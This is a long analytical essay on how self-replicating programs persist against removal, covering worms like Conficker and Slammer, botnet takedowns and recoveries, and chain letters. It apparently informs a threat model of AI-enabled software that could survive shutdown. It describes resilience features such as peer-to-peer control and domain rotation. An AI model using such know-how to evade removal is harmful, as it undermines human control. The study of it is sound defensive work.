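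These experiments are a poor guide to whether a software population could survive attempts to remove it. Tierra's reaper deletes programs only when memory is nearly full, so the deletions stop if the population shrinks, and the reaper can never wipe it out. Core War programs do face opponents that attack until nothing is left, and the most successful ones tended to split into many parallel processes, all of which an opponent had to stop. But the opponent is also a fixed program, and nobody studies the winner and then repairs the simulated computer so that its method no longer works.

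The experiments therefore did not test whether a simple copier could survive people who keep trying to remove it. Ray confined his programs to a simulated computer partly because evolution in real machine code might produce viruses or worms that were "difficult to eradicate", although he doubted that such code could evolve much. He wrote that the viruses and worms of his time could copy themselves but not evolve.

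## Worms that kept spreading without an operator

Unlike the programs in Tierra, worms on the internet face people who study them and repair the weaknesses they use. In a few cases, the worm's maker had lost control of it, lost interest or never had a way to steer it, so the copies were limited to what their code could already do. An expert quoted by Scientific American similarly says that worms before AI could only follow certain instructions from their designer.

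### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It broke into machines through flaws in common network software and by guessing passwords. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, but nobody counted them. The figure appears to come from a guess that the internet then had some 60,000 machines and that the worm had reached about 10% of them. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* counts the worm among the internet-wide disasters that made clear the need for security norms and laws.

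The worm was easy to notice because it often infected the same machine repeatedly, until the copies took up so much processor time that the machine stopped responding. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the code and circulated fixes within about a day, and most sites had removed it within a few days.

Most machines on the internet then belonged to universities, laboratories and the military. Their administrators could switch a machine off, install a repair and phone colleagues at other sites, so the worm had almost no unrepaired machines in which to persist. It had more ways into a machine than Slammer, a far simpler worm that lasted for years, so it is hard to explain Slammer's longer life by the ingenuity of its code.

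### Slammer

Slammer was a worm of 376 bytes, about as many characters as a short paragraph. It infected computers running a Microsoft database program, through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it started shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they regard as a lower bound. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, estimated that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm that reached more machines in total, took 37 minutes to double.

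Slammer spread fast because it was simple. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but Slammer fitted into a single message, so it could send the next copy immediately. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone overloaded networks and led airlines to cancel flights.

The code also had two errors in the part that picked addresses at random. Because of them, a single copy went through a list much shorter than the full set of internet addresses and then repeated it. Different copies started at different points, so together they still covered the whole internet, although the author had not planned it that way.

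Someone other than Slammer's author had done much of the hard work. David Litchfield, a security researcher, found the flaw in July 2002. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, the worm's author borrowed code from a published exploit (a program that uses a flaw to get into a machine).

Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy because few people used that type of message for anything important. Moore and colleagues point out that the blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* explains that the worm existed only in a machine's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. As with Mirai, a machine that restarted without the repair could be infected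 again.

Traces of Slammer lasted for at least eight years. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, reports 20,000 to 30,000 sources a day in 2003 and 2004. On 8 March 2011, Kaspersky still recorded attacks from 711 computers in almost 50 countries. Four days later it recorded only 296, in 18 countries, and the number of machines they attacked had fallen by more than 90%. The company considered the earthquake in Japan, a new set of Microsoft patches and filtering by a large internet provider as explanations, but none fitted well.

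The evidence from later years is less clear. Chindipha and Irwin (2017) recorded an increase in Slammer-type traffic between 2014 and 2016 on their monitoring network at a South African university, though they had expected a steady decline. In November 2016, Ullrich saw about 50 sources a day and could not tell whether they were infected machines or researchers scanning the internet. In early 2023, the network researcher John Kristoff monitored about 300 widely distributed systems for several weeks, and none received a copy of the worm. He concluded in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that it was dead for all practical purposes.

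A few hundred copies were enough to keep Slammer going because each one tried to infect so many addresses. Early on, an average copy sent about 4,000 messages a second. At that rate, one copy would take 12 days to send as many messages as there are internet addresses (about 4.3 billion), and 711 copies would take 25 minutes. Unless a filter blocked them, those 711 copies would on average have found a newly connected, unrepaired server in less than half an hour. Slammer never lost the ability to find machines, so it probably died out because owners gradually repaired or replaced the servers it could infect.

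### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the number of infected systems at about 230,000. The worm used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017, a month before the attack.

Each new copy of the worm first tried to reach a particular internet domain and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody owned the domain until the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it, about seven hours into the attack. Halstead and Righetti call this stop mechanism accidental. Hutchins suspects from flaws in the code that the worm escaped before its makers meant to release it.

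After the domain was registered, many machines still carried copies of the worm, which stayed inactive only as long as they could reach the domain. Altered versions without the domain check kept circulating for years, though most could no longer encrypt files. In June 2017 another worm, NotPetya, used the same leaked material. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did roughly ten times as much damage.

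WannaCry is weak evidence about how long such a worm can last, because it ended early by luck. It does show how much skill can go into fixed code before release. Halstead and Righetti think the parts of WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a year of work by someone with the skills of a state agency.

### Conficker and the people who fought it

Conficker is the best-documented case because defenders kept records of its population for years after its makers had gone. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft repaired the flaw that the worm would use, and the worm appeared on 21 November. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders. It reports that one research institute's monitoring network was receiving attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour, and from 115,000 an hour fifteen hours later.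 In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the repair.

Conficker had a skilled operator for its first five months, so its early success is evidence of what code and a human can do together. In December the operator released a second version that could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. This version reached computers that the first could not, and people who cleaned a machine often reinfected it from their own USB stick. The worm also switched off automatic updates and some antivirus programs.

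The defenders concentrated on cutting Conficker off from its operator. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 internet domains and checked them for new instructions. The operator had to register only one of them to regain control, so the defenders had to register or block all 250 every day. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the companies that manage domains such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed within days to block the domains ending in .cn.

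The operator responded with a new version, which the group called C. Each day it chose from 50,000 domains under more than 100 country-code endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of over 100 countries to cooperate, and the vast majority did. Most of the people doing this work were volunteers with other jobs. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge."

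The effort mostly worked. The group missed a few domains in March 2009, and nearly a million computers moved to version C. Millions of others stayed cut off. In April the operator used the C machines to install fake antivirus software, and Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people paid for it. After that, the operator released no new versions and apparently did not try to send more instructions.

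The group had much less success removing the worm. Its members described this work as an "absolute failure" or "barely even touched". Removal had not been a central goal at first, and some members thought it could never have been a realistic one.

In the months after April 2009, the number of machines infected with the worm's two early versions levelled off at between five and thirteen million, and clean-up efforts had no visible effect on it. Version C fell from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. The Rendon Group's table of features lists ways to break into other machines for the early versions, but only ways to fetch updates for C, from domains or from other infected machines. C was the most sophisticated of the three at defending itself and staying in touch with its operator, but it shrank as one would expect of a population that doesn't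 replace its losses. Press attention, most of which went to C, may also have contributed to the decline.

In May 2009, the antivirus company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some reinfections, which gives a rough idea of how quickly the early versions were replacing lost copies. With five million infected machines, that is one new infection a day for every hundred copies. Because the total was roughly level, the worm must have been losing copies at about the same rate, so the average infection lasted around 100 days. With ten million infected machines, the average would be 200 days. Some machines surely stayed infected for years while others lost the worm within a week, but many of the copies running in late 2010 must have started after the operator's last intervention.

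### Counting infected machines

The domains that the group registered led to servers called sinkholes, which logged the IP address of every machine that contacted them for instructions. Asghari and colleagues used these logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The number of addresses was an unreliable measure of the number of machines because home connections changed addresses at different rates. A German connection typically received a new address every 24 hours, so a weekly count would have included the same computer several times, while a Dutch connection could keep the same address for months.

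The researchers used the average number of different addresses per hour instead. This count misses machines that are switched off, but it makes countries and years comparable. They removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures and divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers. Their results cover 62 countries but exclude India, one of the countries with the most infections, because many customers there share an address.

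Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, two years after Microsoft repaired the flaw and some 20 months after the operator became inactive. The researchers attribute the peak to Conficker running out of vulnerable machines, though companies may also have learned by then to stop it from reinfecting their networks.

After the peak, the population shrank by a nearly constant percentage each year. The annual loss of infections was 37% in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, the population halves every year and a half and takes almost ten years to fall to 1% of its peak.

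Asghari and colleagues tried to fit epidemic models, but preferred a simple curve that grows, levels off and then declines at a fixed percentage rate. The basic epidemic model assumes that no machine is infected twice, but reinfection with Conficker was a major problem for some companies. The basic models also assume constant rates, which is implausible over six years. In some countries, quite different combinations of infection and removal rates fitted the data equally well. The counts therefore show how fast Conficker declined, but not how many new infections were still partly offsetting the losses.

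### What the clean-up campaigns achieved

Six of the countries (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) had national programmes that told internet providers which customers were infected and helped those customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues expected these countries to do better than the others, but found no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of infections. A statistical test of the difference in decline rates gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that a gap at least as large would arise by chance more than half the time. With only six such countries, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

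The researchers found that gaps in the programmes' coverage did not explain the infections, since most were on the networks of ordinary internet providers. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed on the Conficker data, so the providers may not have acted on it. Two North American providers that did notify customers said some ignored repeated warnings and others soon had the worm again, though both providers ranked well on peak infections. In the Dutch experiment with Mirai, cutting customers off worked but emailing them did not, which suggests that notification alone was too weak.

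Finland also had consistently low infection rates. Its authorities and providers had been notifying customers and cleaning machines since 2005, well before Conficker existed. This fits the idea that routine maintenance reduces infections more than a campaign against a particular worm does, although Finland may differ from other countries in many other ways.

Two national characteristics, the share of unlicensed software and a general index of computing and communications development, explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. Other things equal, countries whose share of unlicensed software was one standard deviation above the mean had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries one standard deviation below it. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear that an update will disable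 the copy, although Microsoft offered security fixes for unlicensed copies too.

In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. The owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than the average person to buy a new computer. Asghari and colleagues also found that 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a later botnet, appeared in their Conficker records. Because addresses change, the true overlap may be larger or smaller, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even 6% is high for two rare infections, and it suggests that some computers were vulnerable to almost any malware.

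### The latest counts

In 2015, nearly seven years after Conficker's release, DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses, and eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* gives a figure of 600,000. A member of the working group told eWeek that the worm would remain a problem until the old systems died, because their owners had no motivation to fix them.

Well-kept networks had been nearly free of Conficker for some time. Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, switched off its monitoring for the worm in February 2014 because it produced only a few alerts a day (Jisc, 2014). Conficker was nearly extinct in some parts of the internet while hundreds of thousands of copies remained in others, as in the ecologists' patch models.

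Later figures come from antivirus companies and count the times their software detected the worm. Trend Micro recorded about 2.6 million detections in 2012. According to Dark Reading's *Conficker*, the number was about 290,000 in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in 2017, before the year was over. *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* reports that Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 a month around 2020, mostly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines. These figures show that copies were still trying to spread 12 years after the release. They can't be converted into a number of infected machines, because a single copy can trigger many detections and the totals depend on how many customers a company has and where they live.

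If the million or so Conficker infections of 2014 had continued to shrink by 37% a year, about 3,000 would be left at the end of 2026. At 23% a year, the rate in the countries where the decline was slowest, about 40,000 would be left. Both figures are extrapolations, but the flat detection numbers after 2015 make the higher one somewhat more plausible. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, now treats an infection mainly as a sign that somebody is still running a very old computer.

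### How far the survivors support the idea that no intelligence was needed

Conficker grew for more than a year and a half without an operator, and its copies were still active a decade later, though none of them could learn or plan. A software population therefore doesn't always need intelligence, in its code or its operator, to last for years after its release. Several things limit what else we can conclude from this case.

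People had put intelligence into these worms beforehand. Conficker's makers combined several ways of spreading, and they followed security research closely enough to use an encryption method within about two months of its publication. Some worms took less work. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate of two weeks of one person's work for ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million systems in 2000. For two worms from 2004, they cite estimates of two months of one person's work for Sasser and eight months for MyDoom.

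The number of vulnerable machines was also unusually large. Halstead and Righetti examine the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms, 13 of which appeared between 1999 and 2004. In 2004 Microsoft began to install security patches by default on Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%, and email providers learned to filter out most malicious messages. The only worms on the list since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both of which relied on exploits leaked from a state agency. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the damage estimates behind the list are poor, as does Johansmeyer, but the decline in major worms is probably real. Starting a large population seems to take more skill now that people maintain their machines better.

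The famous survivors are also a biased sample. Johansmeyer's list includes only worms that hit a significant number of companies and reportedly caused more than $800 million in damage. The list would omit a worm that infected 40 machines and vanished, and nobody seems to have counted such failures. Failure was probably common, as it was among the older viruses that IBM and *Virus Bulletin* tracked.

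The Rendon Group mentions three other malicious programs that exploited the same flaw before Conficker did. One of them, Gimmiv, infected a small number of computers in Vietnam and Malaysia, and none of the three became well known. They had much the same unpatched machines available to them, so having many vulnerable machines was not enough for a program to spread widely. The Rendon Group attributes Conficker's early success to its use of several ways of spreading and to its timing, soon after Microsoft had announced the flaw. The comparison is rough, because the other programs may not have been built to spread as widely.

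It is also unclear how hard anyone tried to remove Conficker. The working group put most of its effort into blocking domains to cut the worm off from its operator, and many internet providers seem to have ignored the machines that remained infected. Microsoft made a sustained attempt to remove the worm, distributing a removal tool through Windows updates from January 2009. But the tool could not reach people who never updated, and the worm switched off updates on the machines it infected. Conficker survived these efforts, but it never faced a worldwide campaign to find and disconnect every infected machine.

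Conficker made enough new copies to replace its losses only until about the end of 2010, so after that it was no longer a self-sustaining population in the strict sense. Newer versions of Windows did not have the flaw it used, and no copy could search for another. Slammer had the same limitation and eventually disappeared. A fixed program could persist on old machines for a very long time, but someone else had to find a way for it to infect newer ones.

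## Botnets that survived or returned after takedowns

Conficker never spread to newer versions of Windows because nobody was left to give it a new way to infect them. An active operator can overcome such limits by writing a new version, renting new servers or paying another criminal for access to fresh machines. Takedowns usually cut the operator off from the infected machines. Watching what happens to each afterward helps researchers judge how much of a botnet's persistence depends on this human work.

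### Why a network without a centre is harder to disable

In the simplest kind of botnet, every infected machine contacts the same server for orders. Police who seize that server, or the domain name that leads to it, cut off all the machines at once. If the botnet has spare servers or domains, police can still cut off the machines by seizing those too.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of other infected machines and exchanges orders with them. An order given to a few machines eventually reaches the rest, so no single server is essential. Suppose every machine has 50 others on its list and defenders remove 90% of the machines at random. Each remaining machine has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of having lost all its contacts. Nearly all the other remaining machines can still pass on orders.

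This arrangement has its own weakness, which Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues describe in *SoK*, a 2013 study. Machines in such a network must cooperate but can't verify each other's identities, since a secure check would need a central authority. Defenders can therefore add their own computers to the network. They can't disable it at a single point, but they may be able to disable it from inside if they can replace the contacts on enough of the infected machines.

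### The 2013 study of peer-to-peer botnets

Rossow and colleagues analysed twelve peer-to-peer botnet variants from 2006 to 2012. Four families (Zeus, Sality, ZeroAccess and Kelihos) were still active in November 2012 and together formed eleven separate networks. The researchers tested two kinds of attack on these networks.

One was reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines belong to a botnet. A program can do this by requesting an infected machine's list of contacts, then requesting those contacts' lists, and so on. But most infected computers sit behind home routers or company firewalls and can't receive such requests, so the researchers also placed their own computers in seven of the networks and waited for infected machines to contact them. For the larger of the two Sality networks, requesting lists found 22,351 internet addresses in a day, while waiting for contact found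 912,090. Earlier estimates that relied on requesting lists could have been far too low.

The other kind of attack was disruption. The researchers mainly tested sinkholing, in which defenders get the infected machines to contact the defenders' servers and no longer each other. They tried out prototypes on the live botnets, with these results:

| Family | Addresses seen in one day | How well it withstood sinkholing |
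|---|---|---|
| Sality | 1.0 million | Very well |
| Zeus | 190,000 | Well, because it had a backup channel |
| ZeroAccess (newer version) | 1.4 million | Poorly, though an attack would take time |
| Kelihos | 15,000 (by asking only) | Poorly, like its two earlier versions |

Sality machines recorded which contacts had responded correctly, so defenders found it hard to displace established contacts. Zeus blocked computers that contacted it too often. Its machines could fall back on internet domains if they lost touch with the network, so a lasting attack on Zeus would also need the cooperation of several domain registries.

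The researchers tested partitioning, which breaks a botnet into unconnected pieces, only on single machines. They could isolate a machine in every botnet. A machine behind a router or firewall could stay cut off permanently if it had no backup channel, but a machine that others could contact directly soon recovered because it was still on their lists. Partitioning also leaves defenders without a log of infected machines, which they need to get those machines cleaned.

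Technical resistance did not predict survival very well. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families even though the researchers considered it fairly easy to sinkhole. Presumably nobody had tried yet. Every botnet in the study was open to at least one kind of attack, so "resilient" here means that a takedown would take a lot of time and resources.

The study also covers Storm, which appeared in January 2007, Waledac, which appeared in December 2008, and Kelihos, which appeared in late 2010. Researchers assumed that Waledac was Storm's successor and that Kelihos was Waledac's. Defenders sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but a third version with much the same design was running by the time of the study. If the researchers were right about the succession, the same people or their associates kept a botnet going for about six years by replacing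 the populations that died.

### GameOver Zeus

The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, better known as GameOver Zeus, first appeared in September 2011 and stole banking passwords. Rossow and colleagues saw high turnover, with about 140,000 separate machines in a day and as many as 25,000 new infections a day. The malware reached its victims mainly through spam email, so people had to keep organising new campaigns to replace lost machines.

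In June 2014 the FBI, Europol and police forces from several other countries disabled the network with help from security companies and university researchers. US officials estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. The operation dealt with both channels described in the 2013 study. Court orders helped block the reserve domains, and defenders replaced the contacts on infected machines. CrowdStrike says the 2026 operation against Sality used the same class of technique.

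The United States charged a Russian citizen, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running GameOver Zeus and later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but could not arrest him. A new version appeared within weeks, without the peer-to-peer network, but it stayed far smaller than the original. The infected computers did not rebuild the network without Bogachev. So a botnet can stay down even when the suspected operator is free and has earned a great deal from it. Perhaps rebuilding was no longer worth the risk, or he found other ways to make money.

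### Emotet, which came back from almost nothing

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes the January 2021 takedown, in which authorities from six European countries, the United States and Canada took control of Emotet's several hundred servers around the world.

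Besides seizing servers, the police replaced the malware on some of them with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as part of their regular updates. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file prevented the operators from communicating with those computers but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. Investigators had found about 1.6 million addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

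On 25 April 2021, authorities uninstalled Emotet from infected computers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as effectively wiping out the entire botnet. In the mathematical models, a population that reaches zero stays there, but Emotet returned in mid-November because another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. The Emotet group also set up new control servers. Cryptolaemus, a research group that had helped police with the takedown, had seen the two gangs cooperate in this way before.

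TrickBot was able to provide the starting population for another botnet because its operators had rebuilt it after a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) report that several companies disabled 94% of its core servers in October 2020. Over the next eleven months, the researchers still counted more than 140,000 victims in over 200 campaigns.

The revived Emotet was smaller. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) reports about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022. That is roughly 34,000 a month, compared with about 170,000 a month before the takedown. The counts come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but the takedown seems to have temporarily deprived the operators of most of their reach.

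Emotet's first population depended on people at nearly every stage. Its copies could spread within a company's network, but new organisations became infected mostly when the operators sent convincing emails and somebody opened the attachment. The November return shows the operators' role even more clearly, because few if any old copies were left to start from.

### Mirai's short-lived copies

Each copy of Mirai disappeared when its device restarted, but the population remained large for months. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the infected devices that were searching for new devices to infect at the start of each hour. The count was initially 200,000 to 300,000, rose briefly to about 600,000 at the end of November 2016, and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

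During its steady period, Mirai had to keep infecting devices to replace the ones it lost. In a later study of infected households by Çetin and colleagues, between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notice from the provider. If that took about two weeks and copies vanished at a constant rate, the average infection lasted between 10 and 16 days. A population of 250,000 would then need around 15,000 to 25,000 new infections every day to stay level. Mirai had infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, so it could easily match that pace as long as there were enough open devices.

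Mirai spread with little human attention, but it was a poor example of a self-sustaining population because it relied on servers that an operator had to keep running. Infected devices searched for other devices with factory passwords and reported them to a server, and a separate program then installed the malware. If one operator's servers had gone offline and nobody had replaced them, that operator's part of the botnet would probably have disappeared within weeks as devices restarted.

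Mirai's operators were easy to replace. On 30 September 2016, somebody published its source code. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, though they could not tell whether each had a different operator. By mid-October, two newer botnets had grown and the original was no longer dominant. Investigators identified Mirai's author in January 2017, but by then other people had the code, and running a copy took much less skill than writing it.

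Some of those new operators improved the code. Infections peaked at 600,000 after one of them created a variant that could also infect a type of home router, which temporarily put many more devices within reach, especially in Europe. The German provider Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its customers' routers, and the number of infections fell again.

Between 21 September 2016 and 28 February 2017, infections fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, by 90% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT and by 80% at Claro in Brazil. These three providers accounted for about 30% of the total decline. Antonakakis and colleagues think some network operators may have acted against the malware, although they don't have direct evidence of what each one did. In September, ten networks contained 44% of all infections, so a few determined providers could have removed a large part of the population.

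Mirai's population was harder to clear than Emotet's, even though its individual copies were less durable. Emotet infections could survive restarts and receive updates, but police removed nearly all of them through one system. Unplugging a camera could end a Mirai infection, but defenders had no way to reach every camera at once and keep it clean. Defenders have to slow new infections to reduce a population like Mirai's, because existing copies already disappear quickly without their help.

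### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Mirai's approach still works on cheap household devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that in October 2025 someone used Aisuru, a botnet in Mirai's line, to start a variant called Kimwolf, which could also reach devices on a home's internal network. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but operators of other botnets copied its method and began competing for the same devices.

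In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four botnets contained over three million devices. Operators rented them out for attacks that flood a target with traffic, the largest of which measured about 30 terabits per second. Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad.

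American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other equipment, while the Canadian and German operations targeted the people suspected of running the botnets. About 20 companies and other organisations helped. The stated aim was to interrupt communications and prevent further infections and attacks. Seizing control servers doesn't repair infected devices such as cameras, and the owners of most of the three million devices probably did nothing.

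Court records indicate that Kimwolf resumed operating after the March takedown, according to CyberMaterial. On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running the botnet, KrebsOnSecurity reported the next day. Security Affairs' *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet* (2026) reports that US authorities had charged him on 10 April but kept the complaint secret until the arrest. He has not been convicted.

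Aisuru's control network recovered too, as Censys' counts of its control addresses showed. Those counts don't measure how many infected devices the botnet regained, since an operator can add servers without gaining devices.

Competition between botnets makes this kind of takedown less effective. Removing one botnet's malware from a device can leave the weakness that let it in, so a rival can infect the device. If several operators want the same cameras and TV boxes, disabling the most successful botnet may mainly help the others, and the number of infected devices could stay high even if no individual botnet recovered. The pool of vulnerable devices lasts without any action by their owners, most of whom never learn that their devices are part of it.

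### Sality's operator may have mattered less

Sality lasted for 23 years, and its operator's upkeep may explain only part of that. According to CrowdStrike, Sality attached itself to program files and spread when people shared those files or used the same USB sticks and network folders, so it infected new machines without any effort by the operator. The operator also had little ability to improve the part that spread, because an updated version would have competed with the old one for the same files. The way infected machines communicated had not changed in 20 years.

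Europol estimated that Sality had up to one million infected machines at its peak. By August 2026, a little over 15,000 were left. Some news reports, including *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), give its size as 11 million devices, but that number is the total of internet addresses over the botnet's lifetime, as The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports in its summary of Europol's statement.

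Rossow and colleagues counted about a million Sality addresses in one day in November 2012. If those addresses belonged to between 700,000 and a million machines, the population shrank by about a quarter a year from then until the takedown. Conficker, which had no operator, shrank by 23% a year in the countries where it declined most slowly and by 37% a year in the median country. The Sality counts used different methods, so the similarity could be partly accidental, but there is no sign that having an operator greatly slowed Sality's decline.

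Sality's infected machines depended on an operator for new tasks. CrowdStrike estimates that for the past eight years the main income came from a program that detected when people copied a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with the operator's own. Sality also attacked a Ukrainian forum on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion. The operator determined what the population did, but probably had a much smaller effect on how long copies remained in circulation.

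Sality is thus better evidence that unattended code can last than one would expect from a botnet that had an operator for so long. However, it was not a population that could grow under pressure. By the end it had lost around 98% of its machines, and file sharing between poorly maintained computers was replacing only part of the losses.

Researchers could use the August operation to test this interpretation. Infected machines now contact servers that CrowdStrike controls, so researchers should be able to count the machines. If the population keeps shrinking by about a quarter a year, the operator was probably doing little to sustain it. A faster decline would be harder to interpret, because internet providers are also being asked to help clean the machines.

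### Why some botnets stayed down

Most of the botnets that returned did so for similar reasons. Emotet, TrickBot, Kelihos and Kimwolf all came back while people who knew how to run them were still free. These people could earn money from a working botnet, and they had money or partners to help them rebuild. This explanation fits Qakbot less well. In 2023 authorities deleted its code from infected computers and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that Qakbot and TrickBot were both among the targets of an international operation in May 2025, so seizing some of Qakbot's money apparently didn't end the business.

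Governments can have an even more durable motive to rebuild botnets, because they don't need each network to make a profit. Uren (2026) argues in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that Beijing is unlikely to give up its botnets after several disruptions because they are too useful. The people who build them may also face little risk of arrest at home.

Defenders sinkholed the first two versions of the Kelihos botnet in 2011 and 2012, and a new version followed each time. In April 2017 they sinkholed it again, but this time Spanish police also arrested the operator, Peter Levashov, who later pleaded guilty in the United States. Kelihos did not return after that. One case can't prove that the arrest made the difference, especially since the botnet and the spam market had changed over the previous five years. But it suggests that the earlier takedowns didn't last because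 the operator was free to start again.

But GameOver Zeus stayed down without an arrest, and Emotet eventually became inactive without a second takedown. After Emotet returned, its operators wrote several new modules and kept improving the old ones. WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023) nevertheless found the botnet inactive, most probably because its operators had failed to find an effective new way to infect people. They had long relied on malicious instructions in Office documents, which Microsoft began to block by default in files from the internet in 2022. A 2024 report on Vulners mentions that they tried a different kind of attachment in March 2023, but it mentions no new activity after early April.

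This is important evidence against the idea that free and motivated operators can always rebuild. Emotet's operators had recovered from a police operation that removed almost every copy, but a change that protected ordinary users by default seems to have hurt them more. It reduced the number of easy victims, and the operators' skill could not make up for that.

The takedowns with lasting results varied in method. Those against GameOver Zeus and Kelihos took control of the infected machines' contacts and acted against the backup channels, and police worked with companies that understood the software in detail. Preparation could take years, and Kapko reports that the work that led to the Sality takedown went back to 2017. But similar cooperation failed to keep Emotet down in 2021, so cooperation can't fully explain the lasting results. It couldn't remove the operators' freedom to start again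 or the other infected computers they could use to do so.

The evidence on permanent success is also incomplete, because security companies have something new to report when a botnet returns, while one that stays down gradually disappears from the news. Criminals may also rebuild under another name, as the makers of Storm seem to have done. Police now treat some takedowns as part of a continuing effort. Operation Endgame, which began in 2024, was still disabling malware services in June 2026, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Repeated action makes each return harder, but it has to continue as long as people are willing to rebuild and enough neglected machines remain to make rebuilding worthwhile.

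## Programs and texts that people keep alive by choice

Some populations of programs and texts survive because people knowingly choose to keep them or are persuaded to pass them on, unlike malware on cameras and TV boxes, whose owners mostly don't know they are hosting anything. These programs and texts don't have to break into anything, so they may need even less technical skill than a worm.

### Chain letters

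For most of the twentieth century, people received letters that promised good luck to anyone who sent out copies and bad luck to anyone who didn't. VanArsdale (1998), who collected and classified such letters, estimates that billions circulated over about 100 years.

In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Bennett, Li and Ma studied 33 versions of one chain letter collected between 1980 and 1995. Each was about 2,000 characters long, and nearly all were faded photocopies of typed pages. The researchers think people photocopied a letter until it was hard to read, and then somebody retyped it and made new mistakes. The 33 versions had 15 different titles and 25 different names for the supposed author.

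To work out how the versions were related, the researchers ran a text compressor on each letter alone and on each pair together. Two letters with much text in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. If each letter compresses to 1,000 bytes and the pair to 1,250, the separate total of 2,000 is 60% larger than the joint size, so the pair's relatedness score is 60%. Unrelated letters score 0% and identical ones 100%. The family tree built from these scores grouped the letters well, since versions that shared an unusual feature almost always ended up on the same branch.

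The passages that the letter needed in order to spread hardly changed. Unfamiliar names changed most, because a typist can't tell from the context that a name is wrong. In most older versions, a general lost his life, and the story went on to say what happened before "his death". In later versions he lost his wife, and the text said "her death". Somebody had apparently mistyped one character, and that person or a later typist changed the pronoun so that the story still made sense. Another version combined details from two branches of the tree, so its writer probably had two letters at hand.

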